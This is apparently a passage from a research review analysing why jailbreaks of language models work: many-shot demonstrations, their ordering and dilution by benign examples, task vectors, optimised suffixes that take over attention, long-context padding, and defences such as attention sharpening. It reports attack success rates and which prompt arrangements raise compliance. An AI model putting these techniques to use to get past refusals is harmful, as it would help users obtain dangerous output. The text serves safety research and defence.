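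In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given up to 128 examples of answers in the voice of a character, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. It then answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. The formula predicted the model's probabilities at held-out steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples at which behaviour would switch with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues report similar tests on Qwen and Gemma models, and on a harmless task where the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences had swapped meanings.

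Examples and steering therefore appear to add up in the way the formula requires. Anil and colleagues had found something similar when they combined many-shot prompts with a jailbreak that pits the model's aims against each other, which made harmful responses more likely at every prompt length they tried. But an optimised suffix, which greatly increased harmful responses when there were no examples, had much less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspected that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt, so this result may be of little use for judging how evidence adds up in general.

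The fit is limited evidence for harmful task induction. Agreeing with a narcissistic statement in one word is very different from writing out an answer to a dangerous request. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted four parameters to the average behaviour in each set of data, so the formula had some freedom to match any smooth S-shaped curve. Steering had no clear effect in at least one other model. Even a perfect fit would show only that behaviour changes as if the model were updating odds. Overriding could produce the same curve if every example added a small push against refusal.

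In their study of posterior reweighting, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues applied the same idea to actual harmful requests in seven models that accept images as well as text. With text demonstrations, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8 percent without demonstrations to 29.2 percent with four and 46.9 percent with twelve. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 21.5 to 43.5 and then 61.7 percent. As in the many-shot experiments, more varied demonstrations increased the success rate. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 26.2 to 41.9 percent when eight demonstrations came from eight harmful categories instead of one. Their formula accounts for this by subtracting a penalty for demonstrations that resemble one another, since the second of two similar examples adds little new evidence.

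They also fitted a logistic model to part of their data and used it to predict success rates in the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that number, proportion and variety combine in a regular way.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues achieved these success rates by combining demonstrations with small changes to the text and images, optimised to weaken safety, in both the demonstrations and the final request. With the number of demonstrations fixed at eight, stronger changes raised the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 on text from 34.6 to 51.6 percent. Some of the apparent effect of the demonstrations may therefore have nothing to do with what they teach.

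The two modes themselves are harder to confirm. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues recorded internal vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts and found that two clusters described the vectors better than one, three or four. They interpreted the clusters as the safe and harmful modes. But differences between the contexts could produce similar clusters even if the model did not choose between modes.

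Their version of the theory does help with the disagreement about plateaus. If $q$ is the probability of the harmful mode, the probability of a successful jailbreak is

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,q$$

where $p_s$ and $p_h$ are the probabilities of a harmful output in the safe and the harmful mode. Even if $q$ reaches 1, success can't exceed $p_h$. A model that often refuses in its "harmful" mode would level off, as the Llama models did for Xhonneux and colleagues. Alternatively, the evidence itself could stop accumulating. Nobody has shown which of these happened.

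### Do benign demonstrations count?

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues assume that benign demonstrations count as evidence for the safe mode, and their results are consistent with this. Four harmful text demonstrations were 0.6 to 8 percentage points less effective, depending on the model, when four benign ones were added. However, their description of safe demonstrations includes refusals, which obviously favour refusing. It is less clear that a helpful answer to a harmless question does, because it also shows an assistant complying.

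Dai and Patel studied this harder case and named the three possibilities from the previous section. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of compliant demonstrations matters. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful demonstrations matter. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, and benign demonstrations either amplify or dilute compliance.

The experiments tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, with two random selections of demonstrations for each. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns in the conversation, and by default the benign ones came first. A judge model classified each reply as a refusal or not, so the results are compliance rates. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8 percent of the requests even without demonstrations, so the added context did not cause all of its compliance when demonstrations were present.

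Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total at between 4 and 128 demonstrations and varying the harmful share from none to all. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, compliance differed significantly with the harmful share at every total. This wouldn't happen if the demonstrations taught only a general lesson that "the assistant complies". The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less clear. Its compliance barely changed with the context, and when the benign demonstrations were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones, the results didn't reject the total-count hypothesis at any total. Dai and Patel's claim that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration is therefore a little too strong.

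The rewrites are a useful control for the other three models. They keep the general sentence structure of the harmful requests but replace the harmful subject with a harmless one, and Dai and Patel cut them to a similar length. Compliance still rose with the share of harmful examples, so the increase must come largely from whether the demonstrated requests were harmful.

To find out what benign demonstrations contribute, they then held the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They fitted a logistic model:

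$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

$P$ is the probability of complying, $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and $\beta_2$ measures the effect of the benign ones. A $\beta_2$ of 0 supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution.

For Llama-3.1-8B, $\beta_2$ is −0.178. Going from no benign demonstrations to 31 raises $\log(N_b + 1)$ from 0 to $\log 32$, or about 3.47 with natural logarithms. The log-odds of complying therefore change by −0.178 × 3.47, or about −0.62, which multiplies the odds by about 0.54. If Llama complied half the time without the benign demonstrations, it would comply about 35 percent of the time with them. Because of the logarithm, the next 32 benign demonstrations would multiply the odds by only about 0.88.

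| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by, after 31 benign demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8 percent | −0.178 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4 percent | −0.201 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7 percent | −0.012 | 0.96 | Not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3 percent | +0.032 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is small, and its p-value of 0.011 is probably too low, because the test treats about 42,000 replies as independent when they come from the same 1,404 requests asked repeatedly. The dilution in Llama and Gemma is far too strong for this problem to matter.

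Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of the benign demonstrations would be below 1 in Llama and Gemma and close to 1 in OLMo. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. A competing explanation, that benign demonstrations draw attention away from the harmful ones so that the model learns less from them, can't fully account for this drop. It could at most cancel the effect of the harmful demonstrations. The benign ones must therefore have made Llama more likely to refuse, either through what they showed or because an ordinary conversation makes the model behave more like its usual self.

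The same result is evidence against the simplest form of the attention distraction hypothesis, which predicts that more text of any kind should weaken refusal. In these models, whether refusal weakened depended on what the text contained. The next section covers the effect of length without harmful content.

### What training changes

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when it stopped responding to benign demonstrations. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 benign demonstrations multiplied the odds of answering a harmful request by about 1.37. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After that, the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significant, and it stayed about the same after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

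The earliest version of OLMo apparently treated helpfulness as one general habit, so examples of ordinary help also made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Preference training then separated ordinary helpfulness from willingness to help with harm. Anil and colleagues and Arora and colleagues found that training mainly lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour. In OLMo, training also changed what a benign example counted as evidence for. Dai and Patel did not report whether it changed the weight of harmful examples, which matters more for safety. They studied only one family of models, and only its behaviour, so the cause inside the model is unknown.

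### Order and format

Harmful demonstrations tend to work better when they come last, which the simple Bayesian formula can't explain. Dai and Patel measured this recency effect with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations. Moving the harmful ones from the beginning of the prompt to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but didn't affect GPT-OSS-20B. Putting them in the middle worked no better than putting them at the beginning, so the effect seems to depend on whether some of them are close to the request.

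The order made an even larger relative difference for Gemma when fewer demonstrations were harmful. With 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma complied with 51.1 percent of requests when the harmful ones came last and with 22 to 32 percent in the other orders. With 48, mixing the harmful demonstrations evenly with the rest led to slightly more compliance than putting them last.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues spread the same demonstrations over several turns of conversation and saw the same trends. Unlike Dai and Patel, they inferred that placement doesn't matter, only the accumulated evidence. But their result doesn't conflict with Dai and Patel's, because spreading demonstrations over turns isn't the same as changing their order. Zhang and Mistry's own defence puts benign demonstrations immediately before the request, where the recency effect should make them strongest. On one benchmark,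 adding five of them lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.1 to 36.5 percent.

Giving later examples more weight would make the formula fit the recency effect, but this change is chosen to match the data rather than derived from the theory.

Llama often copies the opening of the example answers even when it refuses. Dai and Patel found that this copying was almost independent of compliance. When the example answers opened with a neutral phrase, Llama copied it 86 to 92 percent of the time regardless of the share of harmful demonstrations, even when the demonstrations made it comply less often.

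When the example answers opened with an agreeable phrase, Gemma, by contrast, used that phrase in 52.1 percent of the replies where it complied and in 0.1 percent of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this as refusal overriding everything the model learned from the context. Another possibility is that Gemma learned a fixed style of refusal in training and rarely departs from it.

The agreeable phrase also affected compliance itself, raising it by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo and lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. In Gemma, this evidence of a willing assistant seems to have counted against complying. A theory in which every sign of compliance raises the odds of complying would need an extra factor to explain Gemma's result.

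### How function vectors add up

If demonstrations really work like pieces of evidence, the model has to combine them somewhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied how this happens for simple tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt they added up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token, which gave the function vector $v$ for the whole prompt. They then blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the final question, and recorded the vector $v_i$ that this example produced by itself. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

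$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

The average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925. When Wang, Wang and colleagues inserted the reconstructed vector into runs without examples, it recovered most of the original vector's effect. They tested prompts with 3, 5 and 10 examples and ran a preliminary check with 20.

This gives the Bayesian account a plausible mechanism. If each example adds its own vector, and the log-odds of a behaviour depend linearly on the sum of these vectors, then each example contributes a separate amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength, within a limited range, which supports the assumption of linearity.

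The weights depend on attention, and a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a hundred examples share the same total as ten. The function vector therefore behaves more like a weighted average than a sum that grows with every example. This could explain why each additional example adds less, but it makes it less clear how a model could keep learning from the hundreds of demonstrations in a many-shot prompt.

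In ordinary tasks, the function-vector heads tended to give more weight to recent examples, which resembles the recency effect in Dai and Patel's experiments. They also gave more weight to informative examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task and the rest identified the correct one. In one task, these informative examples received 32 percent of the attention on examples when the model could not compare examples with each other, and 61 percent when it could. Further interventions showed that this shift in attention was usually the main reason comparing examples improved the function vector.

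A benign demonstration is ambiguous in this way because it fits both "answer everything" and "answer only harmless requests", whereas a demonstration of complying with a harmful request fits only the first. If the same heads were active in jailbreaks, we would expect the model to concentrate on the harmful demonstrations and mostly ignore the benign ones. OLMo roughly does this, but the hypothesis doesn't explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma, where the benign demonstrations seem to have their own effect. This is extrapolation, because the tasks were simple mappings, such as countries to capitals, and none involved safety.

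### Has anyone transplanted the task?

Harmful task induction proposes that harmful examples make models comply by creating a task vector. Harmful examples do make models comply, and other examples create task vectors, but nobody has shown that the compliance is caused by a task vector. No published experiment appears to have extracted a task vector from demonstrations of harmful compliance and inserted it into a run that contains only the plain request.

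The nearest result is in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which compared harmful prompts that a model answered with harmful prompts that it refused, in several languages. Subtracting the average internal vector of the refused prompts from that of the answered prompts gave a "jailbreak vector". Adding it to refused prompts made the model comply much more often, in some cases every time, and subtracting it from answered prompts often brought compliance close to zero. But the prompts contained no examples to learn from, so the vector may only weaken refusal, as prompt overriding would predict.

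A failed transplant would be hard to interpret, because a task vector for harmful compliance could exist and still be too weak to overcome refusal unless the researchers amplified it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single demonstration distilled from the originals, and they confirmed their prediction that such vectors fail on some more complex mappings. A single demonstration is unlikely to jailbreak a model that resists five. Bigelow and colleagues had a related problem with their personas. Steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples had less effect, at equal size, than vectors computed from a single question, and the researchers could not explain why.

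## Does context draw attention away from the harmful request?

Adding text to a prompt almost always takes some attention away from the harmful request. For attention distraction to explain a jailbreak, the drop in attention has to be large in the attention heads that lead to refusal, and it has to be the reason the model complies. Several papers report the drop, but it is much harder to show that it causes compliance.

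### How much attention added text takes

Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long, and a head gives each of these tokens 50 times as much weight as it gives any other token. When a user sends the request alone, it competes only with about 10 formatting tokens, and its share of the head's attention is

$$\frac{20 \times 50}{20 \times 50 + 10} = \frac{1000}{1010} \approx 99\%$$

If the user adds 2,000 tokens of context, the share falls to

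$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 10 + 2000} = \frac{1000}{3010} \approx 33\%$$

The content of the 2,000 tokens doesn't affect this calculation. They could be harmful demonstrations, a chapter of a novel or random words, as long as each gets the same weight. A long jailbreak prompt will therefore reduce attention to the request even if the model complies for some other reason. To interpret this fall, a researcher needs to test a prompt of the same length with different content and check whether the model still refuses the request.

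How far the share falls depends on how much higher the head scores the request than the context. Softmax exponentiates the difference in match scores to get the ratio of attention weights. A score advantage of 3.9 gives a ratio of about 50, 6.9 gives about 1,000, and 9.2 gives about 10,000. The table shows the request's share of attention for these three ratios.

| Weight of a request token relative to any other token | No added text | 60 added tokens | 2,000 added tokens | 64,000 added tokens |
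|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 99% | 93% | 33% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 times | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 91% | 24% |
| 10,000 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 76% |

A fairly small increase in the match score can offset a huge increase in prompt length, so the effect of long prompts depends on how much more strongly the attention heads involved in refusal attend to harmful words than to other words.

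If a head gives a harmful word five times the weight of a harmless one, diluting its attention with extra text lowers both weights, but their ratio stays at five unless the query or the keys change. A change in the ratio is therefore a sign of something other than dilution. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured such a ratio in a reasoning model whose prompt contained a harmful request and a harmless puzzle. As the model's harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the harmful request lost attention relative to the puzzle. The model wrote this reasoning after reading the prompt, so the reasoning could not have changed the prompt tokens' keys. The shift must have come from the query at the end of the response or from the way the model encodes distance.

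This is better evidence that attention moves away from harm than a falling share would be, although the ratio alone doesn't show that the shift made the model comply. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found less attention on the harmful words of the prompt in successful attacks than in failed ones, but this correlation alone doesn't show causation either.

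### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues controlled for length by keeping it fixed and changing only the wording. They used 100 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. They added a 60-token suffix to each request and improved it with an automatic search over 2,000 steps. They then computed the attention rate for every head in every layer. This rate is the attention the request received during the attack divided by the attention it received when sent alone.

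In Gemma2-9B, the median rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same pattern. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its length could explain the initial drop from 1 to 0.8 but not the further drop to 0.3.

In the earlier example, with 20 request tokens that each have a weight of 50, the 60 suffix tokens would need a weight of about 4 each to produce a rate of 0.8, and about 39 each to produce a rate of 0.3. In a head like this one, the search would have turned suffix tokens that attract little attention into tokens that each attract almost as much as a request token.

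However, the median covers all heads, and most of them may have little to do with refusal. A head that tracks punctuation could lose most of its attention to the request without affecting safety. The search also selects for suffixes that make an agreeable reply more likely, so any other effects these suffixes tend to have will grow as the search continues.

Attention to the harmful request also seems to have fallen in models that mostly kept refusing. In a later test with largely the same settings and no defence, the attack worked on only 11 percent of requests in Llama-3.1-8B, and Hu and colleagues describe Gemma2-9B as similarly resistant. If the attention rates come from all 100 requests, the median rate in Gemma2-9B fell to 0.3 even though most attacks failed, so a drop of this size would not be enough to cause a jailbreak.

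### Masking the context

An automatic search produces a series of prompts, from ones that fail to ones that work. Many-shot prompts have no such series, so Hu and colleagues constructed one by taking a finished jailbreak prompt and replacing a random 100, 50, 25, 12.5 or 0 percent of its context tokens with the letter "x". As they masked less of the context, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell. They found this for many-shot prompts, optimised suffixes and prompts that rewrite the text around the request.

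Masking holds the length roughly constant, which rules out the simplest form of dilution. But a row of x's is a poor comparison for readable text because it contains little for an attention head to attend to. Almost any coherent passage would probably attract more attention than the x's, reducing the request's share.

A better control would replace the harmful demonstrations with benign ones of the same length. If attention to the request fell just as far and the model still refused, the fall could not be the cause of compliance. If only harmful demonstrations drew attention away, both distraction and induction would remain possible, since induction also requires attention to the demonstrations. Masking can't separate the two explanations because it removes both what the model learns from the demonstrations and their competition with the request for attention.

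Memory limits also kept the many-shot prompts to eight demonstrations, far fewer than Anil and colleagues needed for their attack to work consistently on Claude 2.0. The results may not apply to prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, where dilution should be strongest.

### Does restoring attention restore refusal?

If distraction causes compliance, restoring attention to the request should make the model refuse again. Hu and colleagues first looked for this effect in two existing defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak and shrinks their internal vectors. Stronger settings of both defences raised the attention rate and lowered the attack success rate.

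But both defences damage the jailbreak text. A suffix that depends on an exact string of tokens may stop working after a few random changes, whatever its mechanism. Attention to the request could return as a side effect.

Their own defence, attention sharpening, changes the attention weights directly. It divides every match score $s_j$ by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax:

$$A'_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m/T)}$$

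This raises every ratio of weights to the power $1/T$. With $T = 0.5$, a token that had 50 times the weight of another would have 2,500 times its weight. In the example with 2,000 tokens of context, the request's share would rise from 33 percent back to 96 percent.

Sharpening can also lower the request's share of attention. Suppose the context is a 60-token suffix and each of its tokens has a weight of 60, while each request token has a weight of 50. The request starts with about 22 percent of the attention, and sharpening with $T = 0.5$ lowers this to about 19 percent. Sharpening favours the tokens that already have the highest scores, and in a successful jailbreak these may belong to the context.

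Hu and colleagues give two reasons why sharpening could work. If attention concentrates on the request, the model detects the harm and refuses. If attention concentrates on the jailbreak text, the model attends too little to the request to give a harmful answer that is on topic. The second case stops the attack by drawing attention away from the request, which is the problem the defence was supposed to correct. A lower attack success rate fits both cases, so it is weak evidence for the distraction explanation.

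Sharpening attention lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts that had all worked before from 100 percent to 51 percent on average, ranging from 75 percent in Mistral-7B to 28 percent in Gemma2-9B. Token Highlighter, which doesn't act on attention weights directly, lowered the average to 48 percent and did slightly less damage to ordinary answers. When the search for a suffix ran against the sharpened models themselves, average success fell from 42 percent without sharpening to 23 percent at the strongest setting. Sharpening is therefore a somewhat effective defence, but this doesn't show that attackers were exploiting a loss of attention.

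A model has to read the harmful request to answer it. If every attention head stopped attending to the request, the reply would be off topic, and a judge would not count it as harmful. Distraction can therefore produce a successful jailbreak only if it is selective or temporary. The heads that trigger refusal might lose the request while other heads keep enough of it to write the answer, or the model might miss the harm when it writes its first few tokens and attend to the request properly afterwards. A median over all heads at the first output token can't distinguish selective distraction from a general loss of attention.

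### Suffixes that take over attention

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests, each presented alone, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then selected the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests.

With the optimised suffix, these heads shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. The model's internal vector at the last token came to resemble those of harmless requests along that direction. With a random suffix, the refusal signal stayed high. Both suffixes had the same length, so the difference must come from their tokens.

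Arditi and colleagues used a length-matched control and chose heads known to matter, so their evidence for distraction is cleaner than a median over all heads. But they studied only one small model and one suffix, and they don't claim to fully explain how suffixes work. They also observed the shift in attention and the drop in the refusal signal together, but didn't change one to see whether the other changed too.

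Ben-Tov and colleagues, working mainly with Gemma2-2B, intervened on 1,000 successful suffix jailbreaks by stopping later parts of the text from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the formatting tokens just before the reply from attending to it, the jailbreak almost always failed. Blocking other parts of the text only occasionally had this effect. The suffix might have worked only by making the model begin its reply agreeably, so they repeated the test with that opening already written in. Blocking the formatting tokens still made most of the jailbreaks fail.

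The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same request, but one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. Copying the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful run into the failed one produced a jailbreak in most pairs. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that information passing from the suffix to these few tokens causes the jailbreak.

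The experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open whether the jailbreak works because the request loses attention or because the suffix adds something of its own. They cut the suffix's connections before the softmax, which shifted its attention weight to the request and the other remaining tokens. This removed the suffix's contribution and restored the request's attention at the same time. Copying the attention outputs has a similar problem, because those outputs include both the request's weakened contribution and the suffix's strong one.

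The defence that Ben-Tov and colleagues propose comes closer to separating the two. It ranks the contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens by attention weight, and scales the top 1 percent down to a tenth. It does this after the softmax, so the other tokens don't receive the weight that was removed. Suppose a head gives 30 percent of its attention to the request and 70 percent to the suffix. Cutting off the suffix before the softmax would give the request 100 percent. Scaling the suffix down after the softmax reduces it to 7 percent and leaves the request at 30 percent.

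This defence reduced attack success from about 60 percent to 9 percent in Gemma2-2B, 16 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by no more than about two percentage points. It gives back none of the weight that the suffix takes from the request, so it should have done little if the suffix worked only by taking that weight. The reduction suggests that much of the suffix's effect comes from what it adds, which is closer to overriding than to distraction.

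The test is confounded, though. Weakening the suffix in early layers changes the queries in later layers, where the request may regain attention. The request also makes up a larger part of the total attention output once the suffix contributes less. And some of the contributions the defence scales down may come from the request itself.

Strong hijacking, in which a suffix dominates the attention output at the end of the prompt, also doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on more kinds of request tended to hijack more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. This was also true when they measured hijacking only in attempts that the model refused, so these suffixes tended to hijack more strongly even when they failed.

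### Do findings on suffixes apply to meaningful text?

There are good reasons to doubt that demonstrations and stories work in the same way as optimised suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared several kinds of suffix on the same 30 harmful requests, including random text, historical facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks that pressed the model to cooperate. The optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any other kind. Handwritten jailbreaks can also succeed, so a jailbreak apparently doesn't need hijacking this strong. The researchers leave it to future work to find out how far the mechanism extends to other attacks.

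The position of the added text also matters, because a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. A suffix therefore can't change how the model represents the request before it, only what happens at the suffix and afterwards. Demonstrations usually come before the request, so they could change how the model represents the request itself, for instance as the next question in a series. Measuring attention from the last token would miss this change, because the request could keep its full share of attention and still carry a weaker signal of harm.

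An optimised suffix also comes from a search that can exploit any weakness in the attention weights. Ordinary text hasn't gone through such a search, so a few pages of a novel are unlikely to suppress the same eight heads as strongly as the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied. The findings on suffixes show that drawing attention away from a request is possible and can accompany a collapse of the refusal signal, but we need separate evidence to know whether meaningful context does the same.

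### Length without harmful content

If dilution alone can cause a jailbreak, harmless text should work as well as harmful text of the same length. Kim and colleagues argue that it does. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of context, on 50 harmful requests that the models refused when asked directly. In one experiment they varied the length of the harmful examples, so that filling the maximum context took 128, 512 or 2,048 of them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens, and the number of examples mostly affected when it began to decline.

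In tests that varied the content of the context, harmless questions and answers were at least as effective as harmful ones in the Llama models. Continuous prose was more effective than questions and answers in the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Meaningless Latin-like filler and a single harmless exchange repeated many times were also at least as effective as varied harmful examples in the Llama models. These results are hard to reconcile with harmful task induction, because filler text doesn't demonstrate any task.

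But all these runs included the role instruction, which already pushed the models towards compliance. When Kim and colleagues replaced the role with a safe instruction and used harmful examples, the models mostly resisted, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum length. An experiment with filler and no role instruction would have better isolated the effect of length.

With the role instruction and harmful examples, attack success first peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then declined, and rose again near the maximum length. Simple dilution also fails to predict this decline, because the request's share of attention should shrink steadily as the prompt grows, and success should keep rising. One possible explanation is that the role instruction loses attention too. A long context might first make the model worse at recognizing the harm, and later weaken the instruction that encourages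 it to comply. Kim and colleagues did not measure attention, so this is speculation.

In another comparison, the content of the examples mattered. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. After tuning, the attack with harmful examples was less effective and the attack with harmless examples was more effective. The lengths were the same for both versions, so length can't explain the reversal. Dai and Patel found that benign examples lowered compliance in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which also conflicts with the idea that length alone explains the attack's success, although they used shorter prompts and no role instruction.

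*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, long text related to the harmful request was considerably more effective than random web-page code. The paper hypothesizes that the model spreads its attention more thinly when the text is related, whereas it largely ignores random text. This would fit the finding that competing content harms performance on retrieval tasks much more than neutral filler does. However, related text could also make the request look like an ordinary part of the subject, which would be closer to induction. The difference in attack success doesn't show which of these happened.

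The disagreement about filler is hard to resolve because the experiments differ in several ways at once, including the kind of filler and the instructions around it. If attention heads attend to Latin-like prose but not to random code, both results could be correct, and the number of tokens would poorly predict how much attention the request loses.

### Padding can also make models refuse more

If context simply distracts a model from the harmful request, refusals should become less frequent as the context grows. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* using agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine. They chose easy versions of harmful and harmless tasks so that the agents could normally complete them, and in most tests they added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, passages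 from fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

With random tokens placed after the task, the four models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rise from about 5 percent to about 40 percent at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fall from about 80 percent, at least by half, at 200,000 tokens |
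| GPT-5 | Stay very high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fall slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jump near the model's maximum length |

The size of the fall in Grok 4 Fast is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, while its results section reports that the rate halved. Either figure would be consistent with distraction, but the rise in GPT-4.1-nano and the jump in DeepSeek-V3.1 are not.

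These rises may not reflect stronger safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent that can no longer find its task among 200,000 random tokens may say that it can't help, and a judge may count this as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent over the same range, so it had clearly become worse at following its instructions. At 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate came back down while its performance continued to decline. Hadeliya and colleagues also used an outside service for every model except GPT-4.1-nano, and that service may add its own safety filters.

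The fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate is equally hard to interpret. By 200,000 tokens, its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero and its score on harmful tasks had dropped severely. It refused less often, but it could no longer do what the user asked. If we measured only refusals, this would look like a jailbreak. If distraction caused the fall, it drew attention away from the whole task, not just the harmful part.

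For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined faster when the padding came after the task description than when it came before, which is consistent with a loss of attention. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models have trouble attending across such a large gap because they rarely encounter one in training. The number of tokens was the same in both positions, so dilution alone doesn't explain the difference, and distance from the task apparently matters too.

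### Harmful requests in long documents

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the request appeared word for word inside passages from books, and a neutral instruction at the end asked the model to put the information together. In three others, the model had to infer the request from fragments, none of which stated it completely. Each condition had versions with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of surrounding text.

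The reported safety ratio is the share of replies that a judge did not rate as completely fulfilling the harmful request. It is more lenient than a refusal rate, since confused or partial answers also count as safe.

| Condition | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Explicit request, Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
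| Inferred request, average of 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Hardest inference, Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 29% | 61% | 64% |
| Hardest inference, Gemini-2.5-flash | 9% | 30% | 36% |

The first row is strong evidence against simple dilution in most of these models. If a head gave each request token 50 times the weight of any other token, the whole request would get about 1.5 percent of its attention at 64,000 tokens. Yet the models fully answered only about 5 percent of the explicit requests at that length, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none. Either the relevant heads give harmful requests much more weight than in this example, or refusal needs very little attention to the request.

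Some safe replies may come from models that overlooked the harmful request. When Fu and colleagues ran a harmless version of the test on GPT-oss-20b, the model's accuracy on explicitly stated objectives fell from 95 percent with no added text to 75 percent at 64,000 tokens. Its safety ratio for explicit harmful requests was 99 percent at that length. If it found harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, it must have found and declined most of them.

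Gemini-3-flash is the clearest exception. Its safety ratio for explicit requests dropped to 55 percent, although the surrounding text contained no harmful demonstrations and no role. Distraction predicts this pattern, and a study of attention in this kind of prompt could show whether the heads involved in refusal attended less to the request. The model's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't do that study.

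For inferred requests, the average safety ratio was already down to 55 percent without any added text. Adding 16,000 tokens lowered it by another 12 percentage points, and going from 16,000 to 64,000 lowered it by only 1 more. Having to combine fragments therefore lowered the ratio far more than length did. Dilution could explain the small second drop only if most of its effect were complete by 16,000 tokens.

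In some models, longer contexts made the replies to inferred requests safer. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking's share of safe replies rose from 29 to 64 percent in the hardest condition, where the model also had to work out a missing link between the fragments, and Gemini-2.5-flash's rose from 9 to 36 percent. These models may have become more cautious, or worse at working out the request, since a reply that missed the request would also count as safe. Fu and colleagues showed that three other models could usually reconstruct harmless objectives from fragments at all lengths, but this doesn't establish why these two became safer.

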